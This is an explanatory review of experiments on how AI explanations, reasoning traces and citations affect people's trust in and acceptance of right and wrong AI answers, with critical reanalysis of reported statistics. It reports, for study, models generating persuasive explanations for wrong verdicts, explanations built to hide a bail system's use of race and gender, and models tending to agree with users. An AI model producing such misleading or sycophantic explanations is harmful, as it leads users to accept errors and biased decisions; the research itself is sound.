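If people like explanations that match their own reasoning, they should prefer highlights made by other people to those made by a machine. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 40 people to answer questions about short texts, and asked some of them to mark the words that explained their answers. The researchers also produced highlights with two machine methods, including integrated gradients. The overlap between the machine and human highlights was only about a fifth.

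A second group of 136 people then judged answers with one of several kinds of explanation, or none. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and believed everything came from an AI. They rated the human highlights as more helpful than those from either machine method, and 1.2 points higher than integrated gradients on a five-point scale. They also rated the human highlights as higher in quality than integrated gradients when the answer was right, but there was no clear difference when it was wrong.

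Pafla and colleagues suspect an explanation confirmation bias, in which people imagine which words they would have highlighted and approve of an explanation that highlights the same ones. The researchers noticed this in themselves while preparing the study. They were pleased when a machine picked the words they would have picked and frustrated when it didn't.

Another possible explanation is that people just wanted to know where to look. One group saw highlights that marked only the AI's answer in the text, and found them about as helpful as the human highlights. Machine highlights scattered across a paragraph don't show people where to look, whether or not they match anyone's reasoning.

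Helpful-looking highlights did not make people more accurate. Participants judged 72% of answers correctly with human highlights, 81% with integrated gradients and 79% with no explanation. With as few as 15 people in a group, these differences could easily be due to chance. Among participants who saw explanations, those who trusted the AI more tended to perform worse (r = −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (r = −0.26).

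The study's design limits what those correlations show. Half the answers were deliberately wrong, and participants accepted about 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. They could therefore have improved almost only by rejecting more wrong answers, which favoured suspicious participants. Participants also rated their trust after judging all eight answers. Nobody told them which answers were wrong, but those who had spotted errors had good reason to trust the AI less, so their accuracy may have caused their distrust rather than the reverse.

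Researchers often build the preference for human-like explanations into their measurements. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that many studies score plausibility by comparing a model's explanation with one that a person wrote. A model then scores well if it imitates the person, regardless of how it produced its answer. People also explain the same decision differently. Two readers may disagree about why a post counts as hate speech, or whether it does, so using a single reference explanation makes one reader's view the standard.

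### Factors people already think important

In everyday decisions, an explanation's fit with people's beliefs can depend mainly on whether it mentions the factor they think matters. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 survey in which 698 Americans read about an AI decision, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. Each person ranked six styles of explanation for the decision and gave their reasons.

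In 135 of the written responses, people liked or disliked an explanation because of a particular factor in it. Applicants for the imaginary loan thought that income and employment should matter, and one wrote that "not being employed is the most critical problem". In the film scenarios, people mentioned browsing history 53 times. Comments about particular factors were rarest for medical diagnoses, perhaps because few people had firm ideas about which measurements should count.

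This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because Ahn and colleagues didn't vary whether an explanation agreed with a participant's beliefs. They inferred the preference from comments by about a fifth of the sample, and all the explanations were supposed to be accurate. People ranked the complete style, which listed every factor, highest overall. They may have wanted full information, or a complete list may just be likely to include whatever factor each reader cares about.

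In 32 comments on the film and loan scenarios, participants also objected to demographic factors such as age, gender or marital status, calling them useless, unnecessary or irrelevant to the decision. Some people worried about profiling. If a system does use those factors, an honest explanation will annoy such readers, and they will prefer one that leaves the factors out.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani studied that danger in 2020, using a bail-decision system that relied on race and gender. They built explanations that closely reproduced the system's decisions but hid its use of race and gender, mentioning only acceptable factors. This is possible because acceptable factors often correlate with objectionable ones, so a rule based on a defendant's record can give much the same results as a rule that uses race. People with legal training were far more willing to trust the system when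 its explanation left out race and gender and cited factors they considered relevant.

In that study, the researchers had to design the misleading explanations. Language models now explain their answers in ordinary prose, and these explanations can mislead without anyone intending it. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer when it generates an explanation, and that models also tend to agree with their users, which makes the explanations more likely to match what those users believe. They cite recent studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, an effect one group of researchers calls "adversarial helpfulness".

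### When fit is a good guide

People should still use what they know when judging explanations. An explanation that contradicts well-established facts is probably wrong, so the pharmacist is right to rely on her beliefs when she rejects the enzyme explanation for pravastatin. Simple explanations are often more probable, and a word in common medical use usually has research behind it. Checking every explanation from scratch would be impossible, and readers with sound knowledge will be right more often if they favor explanations that fit it.

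The study by Pafla and colleagues offers some support for this defence. Participants gave explanations of right answers higher ratings for quality and helpfulness than explanations of wrong ones, and this difference was larger than any difference between types of explanation. Explanations of wrong answers did tend to look worse. (Participants also had the source text in front of them, so some may have spotted the wrong answer first and then marked down the explanation.)

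The defence depends on the reader's beliefs being sound and relevant to the case. The man taking pravastatin correctly believes that some statins don't mix with grapefruit, but he wrongly applies this to pravastatin, so the wrong explanation fits his beliefs better than the right one would.

Judging explanations by how well they fit existing beliefs also works only if explanations of wrong answers fit less well than explanations of right ones. A doctor who invents a reason for a bad diagnosis may struggle to make it coherent, and a colleague can notice. If a language model can write an equally plausible explanation for any answer, plausibility no longer helps readers tell which answers are right, even if they know what a good explanation looks like. They would need to know something specific that the explanation gets wrong.

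Knowledge of the subject can even mislead a reader who wants to know how a system works. A lawyer may know which factors ought to decide bail. This helps her judge whether a decision is justified, but not find out which factors the system used. If she accepts an explanation because it cites the proper factors, she will trust a biased system whose explanation leaves out the bias and may reject one whose explanation reveals it.

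## What adding an explanation does to the acceptance of right and wrong answers

If a model can argue for a wrong answer as fluently as for a right one, adding an explanation should make people accept both more often. Researchers test this by showing the same answers to some groups with an explanation and to others without. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others, explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. Most experiments with language models have had similar results, though some researchers have found that explanations can reduce overreliance.

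### Exam problems that judges could not solve

Palod and colleagues gave their entrance exam problems to high-school graduates because they wanted judges who could follow an explanation but couldn't work out the answer themselves. The participants had no sources to consult, and half of the answers they saw were wrong. Each participant earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. The first group saw only the problem and the AI's answer. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words instead. The fourth saw a supporting explanation, in which a second model argued in up to 250 words that the answer was correct. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with up to 250 words for the answer and up to 250 against it.

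| Display | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Precision | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning summary | 64.6% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 56.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Supporting explanation | 75.0% | 58.4% | 56.2% | 58.3% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 59.1% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
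| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 57.9% | 60.4% | 0.58 | −0.42 |

Palod and colleagues report H (under the name "recall"), accuracy and precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right. The other columns follow from these. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of H and 100 − F, so

F = H + 100 − 2 × accuracy

with everything in percent. For reasoning traces, that gives 76.0 + 100 − 120.8 = 55.2. The researchers also give the acceptance of wrong answers directly in a separate table, where the values differ by up to 1.2 points but show the same pattern.

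People who saw only the answer were close to guessing. Adding the supporting explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 5. With the two-sided explanation, acceptance of right answers rose by 7 points and acceptance of wrong answers fell by 6. People's threshold for accepting an answer was almost the same as with the answer alone, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

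Reasoning traces seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in the study by Palod and colleagues. The paper concludes that traces and supporting explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference, but its own figures don't support this for traces. Judges who saw traces were as accurate as those who saw two-sided explanations, and their d′ was slightly higher. Compared with people who saw only the answer, they accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers but only 2 points more of the wrong ones (or no more, according to the separate table). Traces were also persuasive, since they lowered the threshold for accepting an answer.

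The researchers also compare the displays on F0.5, a score that combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight, because they consider accepting a wrong answer worse than rejecting a right one. They report 0.606 for two-sided explanations, the best score, and 0.589 for traces. But applying their formula to the precision and recall they report for traces gives 0.608.

In the main text, "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, contrary to the claim in the introduction that traces and supporting explanations raised it. With the supporting explanation, people accepted more wrong answers, but false trust fell because their acceptance of right answers rose by a larger proportion.

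Which display is better depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, accuracy would be about 73% with traces and 66% with two-sided explanations. If it were right only 10% of the time, accuracy would be about 48% with traces and 55% with two-sided explanations. A designer who mainly wants to stop people accepting errors would choose the two-sided display in either case, because it had the lowest rate of accepted wrong answers (F).

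These comparisons are imprecise because each display produced only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If the judgements were all independent, the 95% margin of error on each d′ would be about 0.35, so the difference between 0.58 and 0.54 could easily be due to chance. Two-sided explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong answers from 53.3% to 46.9%, but that 6.4-point drop is well within its margin of about 14 points. The rise in right answers accepted with traces is the firmest result here, as it is a little larger than its margin. The true margins are probably wider, because each person made eight judgements and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone. The main text reports no significance tests.

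It is also unclear why traces would help. Readers with high-school mathematics may be able to follow some of the steps and notice when one fails. Expressions of doubt in the traces may also help. The published example, about the value of an integral, includes a question about whether a rule just used is always valid, followed by a check. If such doubts are more common on problems the model gets wrong, readers could use them as a sign of error without understanding the mathematics.

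Calculations from the published helpfulness ratings suggest that participants accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they said the trace had helped them understand the AI. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. A trace that makes sense to the reader therefore seems to be a very poor sign that the answer is right. However, participants rated the trace after deciding whether to accept the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

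### Judges who knew the problem

Palod and colleagues also split the results by their "familiarity" rating, which measures topic knowledge because they asked people whether they could solve the problem. People who said they immediately knew the answer had to give it before seeing the AI's. In the table, the first figure is accuracy and the second is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

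| Display | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Reasoning summary | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| Supporting explanation | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |

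People who said they knew the answer did well without an explanation. The supporting explanation barely helped people who couldn't solve the problem. Their accuracy stayed near chance, and more than half of the answers they accepted were wrong.

The researchers recommend two-sided explanations for people who are unsure of themselves. That fits the results for the middle group, but among people who couldn't solve the problem at all, traces did slightly better on both measures. Among people who knew the answer, accuracy was lower with two-sided explanations and traces than with the answer alone. Reading a long argument might lead a knowledgeable person to abandon a correct judgement. But this group was probably tiny, since the researchers had picked problems that participants were unlikely to know, and an accuracy of 61.5% is consistent with 8 correct judgements out of 13.

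### Arguments for the wrong verdict on a headline

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 589 Americans. Participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their rating. Some groups judged news headlines and others judged trivia. Half the groups saw only a label ("This is false"), and the rest also saw a reason.

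To get explanations for wrong verdicts, the researchers had GPT-3 complete the sentence "This is true because…" for false headlines and "This is false because…" for true ones. They call the results deceptive explanations, although the model was only finishing a sentence. They kept the explanations that were closest to the headline and least repetitive, so participants saw better arguments than the model usually produced.

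Wrong labels made people believe false headlines more and true headlines less, and adding an explanation strengthened both effects. In the researchers' regression, the wrong label alone had a coefficient of 0.71 for belief in false headlines and −1.72 for belief in true ones. The explanation added another 0.32 and −0.72, so most of the harm came from the label.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, and suggest that this is because falsehoods are more novel or more emotional. But the comparison uses the size of the change, so the difference may instead arise because people who already lean towards the truth have less room to move when the AI agrees with them than when it contradicts them. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

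The researchers had planned to look at whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is true. An invalid explanation only appears to support the verdict. For false headlines, people believed the AI less when its explanation was invalid (a coefficient of −0.35), enough to cancel the extra persuasion that explanations had added on average. The researchers found no reliable difference for true headlines. In an often-cited 1978 study by Ellen Langer and others, people complied with a request more readily when it came with a reason, even an empty one. The results for false headlines suggest that people do notice some empty reasons.

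Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot logical flaws. That would help against arguments with a missing step, but a valid argument can start from a false premise, as the chatbot's case against grapefruit juice does. If gut enzymes broke down most of the pravastatin, blocking them would make the drug build up. Training in logic wouldn't reveal the error, because the reasoning is valid and the mistake is in the premise about pravastatin.

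Confidence in one's own knowledge gave no protection either. Among people who saw deceptive explanations, those who rated themselves more knowledgeable believed false headlines slightly more (0.18). The two studies' self-ratings measure different things, which may explain why this looks like the opposite of the exam result. The exam participants rated themselves before seeing the AI's answer and had to back up any claim to know the answer. The headline participants rated themselves after the AI's feedback, and a fluent explanation could have made them feel well informed. Scores on a test of resisting a tempting first answer did not reliably predict how far wrong verdicts moved people.

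### One answer at a time

People may notice a bad explanation more easily if they have a better one to compare it with. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being reporters who used AI assistants to choose headlines. The responses came in eleven styles. Some had no explanation, some explained the choice before or after giving it, and some had an explanation that the researchers had told the model to make up.

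When participants rated each response separately, its style made no reliable difference to how much they trusted the assistant (p = 0.60). They trusted nearly all of the responses, with average ratings close to 4 out of 5. But when they ranked responses against each other, they put those with an explanation above one without, and genuine explanations above made-up ones.

The ranking result has flaws. The response without an explanation opened by saying that the assistant had thought carefully about its answer, and some participants gave this kind of claim as a reason for distrust. They may have ranked the response lower because of that claim rather than the missing explanation. Ranking also forces people to express a preference, however slight. And a headline has no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether explanations led anyone to accept more errors.

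Even so, chatbot users normally see one answer at a time, and participants who saw answers that way didn't penalise made-up explanations. Finding no difference there doesn't contradict the exam study, in which people saw a single display and those shown an explanation accepted more answers. Sharma and colleagues asked people how much they trusted an assistant, and such ratings follow behaviour only loosely. A two-sided explanation might work partly by putting a comparison inside a single answer, but none of these studies tested that.

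### Narratives that make people reject good ideas

In September 2026, the trade press reported that AI explanations had led experienced evaluators to turn down promising proposals. The reports appear to be based on the experiment in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the 228 evaluators included 72 experts and 156 community volunteers. They screened 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which supports social ventures. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

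Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject. Rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions more than recommendations alone did. Evaluators followed a rationale more when it was persuasive and when it was consistent across the criteria. Lane and colleagues think evaluators used coherence as a shortcut for judging quality.

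Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version of the paper, in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The 2025 version had found that both led to better decisions than people made alone. The later version also reports that rationales substantially increased false negatives, meaning entries that evaluators rejected but an independent expert panel thought should advance. The researchers attribute this to the loss of "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules the AI. Nobody yet knows which of these ventures would have succeeded, so the panel's view is only a stand-in for the truth, but the result does show that the rationales moved evaluators away from expert opinion.

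Medical students show the same trade-off more clearly. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, had 257 of them make 3,855 diagnostic decisions for money. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. Because these effects are nearly equal in size, explanations would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 52% of the time. Most medical systems worth using should be right more often than that, so explanations could raise a hospital's average accuracy even while its doctors caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

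### Persuasive wording and sheer length

Compared with no explanation, the rationales in these studies add persuasion, detail and length all at once. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tried to isolate persuasion. They asked 320 people to use a table of facts about a person to predict whether that person would pass a course or earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o. Three quarters of them also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

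Accuracy did not change reliably as the explanations became more persuasive (p = 0.44), although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to fall. How often people followed the AI varied with the display (p = 0.03), and explanations raised it for both right and wrong predictions. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation between people. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive versions may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but the researchers treat this as a finding to retest. The extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put some readers off.

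The three kinds of explanation were of similar length, so length doesn't account for the differences between them. In other work, length is hard to separate from persuasion. Marusich and colleagues cite research in which asking a model to be more persuasive also changed how much it wrote, and limiting the length could make the text less convincing. According to Palod and colleagues, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimate a language model's accuracy when they see its default explanations. A long explanation could add to this overestimate by suggesting effort or expertise.

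The exam study gives some reason to doubt that length alone makes people accept more answers. Reasoning summaries and supporting explanations had the same limit of 250 words, yet people accepted more answers with the supporting explanation, by about 10 points for right answers and 6 for wrong ones. The difference in content seems a more likely cause. A summary describes what the model did, including anything it left unresolved, while a supporting explanation gives reasons to accept a conclusion. Full traces were much longer than summaries, and people who saw them also accepted more answers, but most of the increase was in right answers. If length only inflated confidence, acceptance of right and wrong answers should have risen about equally.

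### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) has the opposite finding in its title. The paper treats overreliance as the result of weighing the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. On this view, people who accept a wrong answer may have reasonably decided that checking was too much trouble, and weren't necessarily persuaded by the explanation.

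A simple inequality captures the idea. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, q the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer and k the cost of checking in time and effort. Checking pays when

p × q × L > k

An explanation can reduce overreliance by lowering k or raising q. Finding a way through a maze, for example, may take minutes, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can see within seconds whether the line crosses a wall. A paragraph about why the route is sensible would not help, because the reader would still have to trace the route.

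Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes how Vasconcelos accounts for earlier failures. In one experiment, people worked with an AI on reading comprehension. They could check its work by doing the reading themselves or by studying its summary and explanation. Since both were equally hard, she wasn't surprised that people simply accepted the AI's decision.

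The exam study fits the account well. Half the answers were wrong and each judgement was worth 25 cents, so even a perfect check would have earned a participant only 12.5 cents more per answer, on average, than accepting it blindly. To earn that, they would have had to solve a problem from one of the harder entrance exams in the world, in a session meant to cover eight problems in 20 minutes. The supporting explanation gave them more to read but no easy way to find a mistake.

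In other experiments, checking the explanation could not have shown whether the AI was right. The table of facts about a student doesn't determine whether the student passed, so a reader could confirm every statement in the explanation and still not know. The same is true of a health venture that has barely begun. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld make verification central in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). According to its subtitle, explanations "rarely enable complementary performance", meaning a result better than either the person or the AI could achieve alone.

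The two sets of results probably differ because of how much effort it took readers to find an error. Explanations reduce overreliance when they expose an error that the reader can find with less effort than doing the task. Otherwise, an explanation mostly gives the reader more reasons to accept the answer. This fits the headline experiment, where readers could spot a missing logical link from the text alone and found invalid explanations less persuasive, but couldn't spot a false premise without looking it up. Showing source passages with the explanation further reduces the effort of checking, at least for people who read the passages.

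People may check less when they are given an explanation, even if checking is easy. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking test of a system that suggests changes to hospital shift plans. The plan was on the screen, so users could compare each suggestion with it. When the system added explanations, users looked at those more and at the plan less. They welcomed the explanations, but accepted about as many suggestions as before and were no more confident. The researchers conclude that people used the explanation in place of their own checking. The innovation researchers suspect something similar of their evaluators, although here it didn't change what people accepted.

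The inequality also implies that people will check less as AI systems improve. If only 5% of the exam answers had been wrong, a perfect check would have earned 1.25 cents per problem instead of 12.5. Checking an explanation would then have to take a tenth as much effort to be worthwhile, unless the remaining errors had much worse consequences.

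## How citations and links affect trust, whether or not they are checked

A link to a source makes an answer easier to check, but it can also persuade people who never open it. Many readers seem to trust a cited answer because someone could check it, even if they don't check it themselves.

Trusting citations without checking them makes some sense when the author is human. An author who cites a page that doesn't support the claim may be caught if a reader looks it up, so people who are bluffing have a reason to leave citations out. A language model has no reputation to protect in that way, and it can produce an irrelevant or invented reference as easily as a good one.

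Some participants in an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, said that sources affected their trust. One wrote that sources made an AI's answers feel "more credible", and another called missing links "a red flag". Of the 308 participants, 29 said they had gone against the AI when it gave no sources. In a smaller preliminary study, some people took citations as a sign of how the AI had reached its answer. Participants in the exam study treated explanations written by a second model in much the same way.

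### The same answers with and without references

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) measured how much trust references add when the text stays the same. The study used Google's AI-generated answers to nine search queries, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime, and how often adults need vaccines. Li and Aral randomly assigned 4,927 American adults to six groups. One group of 814 saw the answers without references, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable references. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and the average of the five was the trust score. They also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

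References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121. Both effects are small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Colour highlighting that marked statements as well supported or poorly supported lowered trust by 0.157 points.

The main analysis found strong evidence that references affect trust, but it treated each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine different people. Li and Aral also ran a stricter test, reshuffling participants among the groups 500 times to see how often chance would produce a gap as large. This gave p = 0.030 for trust and p = 0.044 for sharing, so the effects are probably real, but the evidence is not overwhelming. References reliably raised trust for only three of the nine queries.

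One of those three was about government policy to fight inflation, and Google's answer was wrong. It included remedies for deflation, the opposite problem, such as raising government spending and cutting taxes. It even cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". People still trusted the answer more with its references than without them.

For seven of the other queries, Li and Aral also prepared versions with one bad link. Five of these links were broken and two led to irrelevant pages. Each person in the reference group saw the bad link in three of the seven answers, chosen at random. With a bad link, trust was 0.021 points lower and willingness to share was 0.008 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

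Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". Their data support a narrower claim, because they replaced only one link per answer and left any others intact. The margin of error also includes a drop in trust of about 0.05 points, half of what references added. For the two queries with an irrelevant link, the margin was about 0.13 points either way, larger than the whole effect of references, so the result is almost no evidence about how irrelevant links affect trust.

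Participants probably didn't notice the bad links, since they spent about as long on those answers as on the others and clicked about as often. A broken link looks the same as a working one until someone opens it, so these findings don't show that people would ignore a bad link if they found one.

### One citation, five citations and random ones

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each typed ten questions of their own into a website, and ChatGPT answered in at most three sentences. Depending on the group, answers had zero, one or five citations. The citations appeared as numbers, and participants could see the web address by hovering over one.

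The "valid" citations were the top results of a Google search the researchers ran on the finished answer, so they were relevant pages but not the model's sources. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 saw random ones taken from other participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. This fits the idea that people treat a citation as a signal that an answer can be checked, and that one link is enough to send it. If they had treated citations as evidence, five should have been more convincing than one. However, with averages already above 8, there was little room for extra citations to raise trust.

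In an analysis that controlled for age, education and other characteristics, valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points compared with no citations. Trust was 0.268 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, so it was only 0.126 points higher than with no citations. That difference could be due to chance, although the abstract states that citations increased trust even when they were random. The paper's only direct comparison is between answers without citations and answers whose random citations people had checked, and it found no reliable difference.

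The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. If lasting differences between people accounted for 30% of the variation in ratings, the true margins of error would be nearly twice as wide. The benefit of valid citations would still be statistically significant, but the penalty for random ones would not.

### Why bad links seemed to matter in only one experiment

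Bad citations were easier to notice in Ding and colleagues' experiment than in Li and Aral's. Ding and colleagues replaced every citation in the random condition, while Li and Aral replaced one link in an answer. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment could check a citation by moving the mouse over its number, which takes less effort than opening a page, and a web address about an unrelated subject is easy to spot. They had also chosen their own questions, so they knew what a relevant source might look like.

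Visibility doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because participants checked the citations for just under 10% of answers (193 of 1,976). When people checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average. If they checked one in ten answers with random citations, these lower ratings would explain only about 0.07 of the 0.268-point penalty. The rest would have to come from answers whose citations nobody checked.

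Ding and colleagues found no drop in trust after someone checked a random citation, which is evidence against the idea that seeing one irrelevant address made people distrust later answers too. The people who got random citations may have been a little less trusting by chance, so the two studies may not conflict. Both suggest that citations raise trust slightly, and neither gives strong evidence that the quality of the citations affects people who don't check them.

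Neither study tested links like the ones shown to the man taking pravastatin, which lead to carefully written pages about a different drug. Such links should be harder to notice than random or broken ones, and they might reassure even people who check them quickly.

### Lower trust among people who check

Ding and colleagues found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. The abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, but participants chose which citations to check. People have more reason to check the source of an answer they doubt, so the distrust may have come first. The researchers predicted this, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. To show that checking itself lowers trust, an experiment would have to randomly assign people to check or not.

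Some of the recorded checks may also have been accidental. Of the 101 people who saw five citations, 59 moved the mouse over at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw a single citation. Five citations may have made people more curious, but they are also easier to touch by mistake than one.

Kim and colleagues recorded actual clicks and found a similar pattern. They asked people to rate how well each answer was justified, from 1 to 7. When the AI was right, people who had opened a source gave an average of 5.04 and those who hadn't gave 5.29. When the AI was wrong, the averages were 4.08 and 4.87. The larger gap for wrong answers suggests that people also reacted to what they read, because the gaps should be similar if the only difference were that sceptical people click more. However, people may have opened sources more often for wrong answers that already looked weak.

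### How often people open sources

The best field data come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, with their consent. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in just 1% of visits to pages with a summary, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

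People check far more often in experiments, and how often depends on the setting.

| Study | Setting | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, preliminary study | 16 people thinking aloud as they used ChatGPT | Clicking a source | 63.8% |
| Kim and colleagues, main experiment | Online, with factual questions to answer | Clicking at least one source | 25.8% of answers with sources |
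| Ding and colleagues | Online, with people's own questions | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Pew Research Center | Ordinary Google searches | Clicking a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits |

People in a study know they are being observed, and participants in Kim's experiments had to find the right answer. The right answer matters less in many everyday searches, and a person who already suspects it may only want confirmation. A low click rate therefore doesn't mean that people accept 99% of AI summaries without thinking.

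Pew's method also misses some checks. Pew counted a click only if it was the person's next step and went to one of the first three cited sources. It collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, and some may have changed by then. These limits could make the true rate somewhat higher than 1%, but probably not close to the rates in the experiments.

People also clicked on ordinary search results in only 8% of visits when there was an AI summary, compared with 15% when there wasn't. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without. The summaries may not have caused these differences, because they appeared more often for long searches and questions, and someone who asks a question may need only a short answer, with or without AI.

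*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also reports figures of 1% for clicks on cited sources and 15% for clicks on results when there was no summary. It defines the clicks in almost the same way as Pew, so it probably analyses the same data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Experiments on real websites can separate the effect of AI answers from the effect of the question. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses one that The Washington Post ran on its site in October and November 2024, with 37,561 readers. Some saw only ordinary search results, and others also saw an AI answer that cited up to five articles. According to the paper's subtitle, AI search diversified readers' collective attention, but this doesn't show whether they opened an article to check the answer.

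### When sources reduce overreliance

Kim and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI gave sources, even though few people open links. Unlike the two trust studies, their experiment measured whether people agreed with the AI.

Each of the 308 participants answered eight two-choice questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers had tested the questions on other people and kept those that fewer than half got right. Theta was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three sources, both or neither.

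In the table, the acceptance rates come from the paper, and d′ and c follow from them.

| Display | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones (d′ was negative), because the researchers had chosen questions on which people's intuitions tend to be wrong. Adding sources raised d′ by 0.49 and barely changed the acceptance threshold. Explanations mainly lowered the threshold.

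When there was already an explanation, sources raised d′ by only 0.27. Each acceptance rate is based on about 300 judgements, so a rise of that size could be due to chance, while the rise of 0.49 probably isn't. People also clicked slightly less when they had an explanation (25.0% against 28.2% for right answers), but that difference was not statistically significant either.

Sources still made wrong answers look better. When the AI gave no explanation, sources raised ratings of how well a wrong answer was justified from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. They also raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43, although some of those people had rejected the AI's answer. A list of links can therefore make wrong answers look better even when people accept fewer of them. This may be why sources look risky in studies that measure trust but helpful in a study that measures acceptance.

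Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source and 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered sources. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had clicked on a source, 24.2% if they saw sources but didn't click, and 19.5% if no sources were shown. Clicking was also associated with higher accuracy when the AI was right (81.7% against 74.8%).

From these figures, a little over half of the improvement on wrong answers came from cases where people clicked. This division is rough, because people chose when to click and those who did may have been more careful anyway. People who didn't click also did better than people without sources, though the reason is less clear. They may have learned something from the web addresses, or become more cautious after opening a source on an earlier question.

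Even people who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers. They may have skimmed the page, opened one that didn't settle the question, or trusted the AI over what they read. Opening a source is therefore a poor measure of whether someone read and used the evidence.

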